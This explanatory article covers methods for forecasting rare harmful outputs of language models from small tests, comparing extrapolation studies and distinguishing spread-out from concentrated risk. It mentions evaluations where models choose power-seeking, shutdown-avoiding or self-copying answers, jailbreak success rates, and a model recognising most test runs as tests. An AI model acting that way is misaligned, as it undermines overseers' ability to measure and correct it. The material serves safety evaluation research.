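In one set of tests on misuse, a model without safety training wrote up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, trying to elicit the answer. In most of the tests, the elicitation probability was the chance of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, because a single pass through the network is enough to calculate either. For two Claude models and their base versions, the researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation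 probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

In the other set, on misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The "queries" were 100,000 system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities, and the elicitation probability was the chance that it chose the misaligned answer.

The baseline, a log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

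| Test | Measure | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse | Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

Jones and colleagues used 900 misuse queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts fell within one order of magnitude of the true value. Among their misuse forecasts more generally, 72% did. If the 72% covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02.

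Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight line underestimated the risk of the worst misuse query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The small errors on misaligned actions are less impressive than they seem, since the log-normal method also estimated worst-query risk well there. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods were about equally accurate.

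In a more realistic misuse test, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted how many contained the key word. The forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 in 75% of the cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but some later query did.

Jones and colleagues list several limits. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so it depends on which queries happen to be in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the straight part of the tail. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while real ones can involve billions of queries. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution, but real users find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to it.

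### Later tests

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* removes one weakness by using importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer instead of the chance of a specific sentence. The paper used 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests as a test set and accurately predicted the risk from the worst query in the remaining 70%, which simulated deployment. This was an easy test of extrapolation because the simulated deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and contained rewordings of the same requests.

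Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, obtained much worse results with real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

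They trace such errors to three sources. Random variation in the top scores affects every model and usually makes the forecast too high. The tail may also be curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, the deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the test lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

In one example of a test missing a rare kind of input, a reinforcement learning agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contain many traps. A test of 96 grids has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 grids has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary grids.

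Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, measure the forecast's error and train the model to reduce it. To keep the model from becoming riskier, they block the parts of each update that would raise a risk score. The training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 on the grids and about 60 for a language model guarding a password. But the training inputs included the rare kinds, so the results don't show that the training helps with triggers nobody has thought of.

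Developers can avoid extrapolation by running a very large test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had a new model write the next response and counted the misbehaviour. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. They predicted that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and the real software. Counting also can't reliably detect very rare failures, since a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10 million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million conversations.

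All such forecasts assume that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. That is uncertain because a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked, could identify at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, while it mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests.

### Spread-out and concentrated risk

Two models can fail equally often for very different reasons. Suppose both fail once per million queries on average. One has spread-out risk, meaning that every query carries a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The other has concentrated risk, meaning that one query in a million makes it fail every time and the rest never do. If $P(x)$ is the share of queries that are x, the average failure rate is

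$$\sum_x P(x)\,p(x)$$

and comes to 0.000001 for both. Zhao uses a version of this sum for conventional software, in which $p(x)$ is always 0 or 1 because a fault in a fixed program causes a failure every time the same input triggers it.

| | Spread-out risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate risk over a million queries | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.000001 | 1 if a trigger occurs, otherwise 0 |
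| Behaviour frequency, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Failures when the failed query is repeated 100 times | almost certainly 0 | 100 |

If every query arrives only once, the number of failures in use can't distinguish the two models. Repeating a query that failed can.

We can decide what to investigate in each case by dividing the event into a baseline, the features' contributions and a remainder. When the risk is spread evenly across queries, the baseline is 0.000001 and the failed query had exactly that probability of failing, so its features contribute nothing and the remainder is 0.999999. Studying that query is pointless because any other query was equally likely to fail. We need to explain the whole distribution: why training left a small probability of this behaviour on every query, and why the sampler can select it.

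When the risk is concentrated in particular inputs, the features contribute 0.999999 and the remainder is zero. The random draw made no difference, so we need to explain why the input triggered the failure. An investigator can change the input one part at a time until the failure stops, then look for the responsible feature in other queries.

Spread-out and concentrated risk also need different remedies. Truncation or a lower temperature can reduce spread-out risk but won't stop a model that fails on a trigger whatever the random draw. Filtering out the trigger prevents only the concentrated failures. Concentrated risk depends on who uses the model, since one person may send the trigger every day and another never.

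Under greedy decoding, all risk is concentrated in particular queries, because the only randomness is in which query arrives. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding to estimate how often random prompts make models write excessively long or repetitive answers. Their estimates for the same model varied substantially depending on how they generated the prompts.

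The method of Jones and colleagues can estimate the risk of a large deployment from even a small test when the risk is spread out, because every test query then has the same elicitation probability. It will probably miss concentrated risk, since a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no trigger, and the other queries' scores give no evidence that one exists. The method is most useful between these extremes, where some queries come closer to failure than others.

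In sampled language models, the risk seems to be spread unevenly across many requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that Llama 3.1 8B's greedy answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but that 10,000 samples per request produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them. Much of the risk therefore came from improbable answers to many different requests, but it was far from evenly spread, given the large effects of rewording described earlier.

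For a single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that this chance, averaged over many mathematics problems or jailbreak prompts, often falls much more slowly, because success probabilities vary widely and some are close to zero. For example, if half the jailbreak prompts succeed 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, about 50% of the prompts still haven't worked after ten attempts each. If every prompt had the average success rate of 25%, only about 6% would still have failed.

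*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studied models with accuracies above 99.9% and found that their errors clustered in certain regions of the input space. Sampling those regions more heavily made it possible to distinguish models whose failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

When there are many triggers, investigators should start with the ones that cause the most harm in use, which aren't necessarily the most numerous. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.
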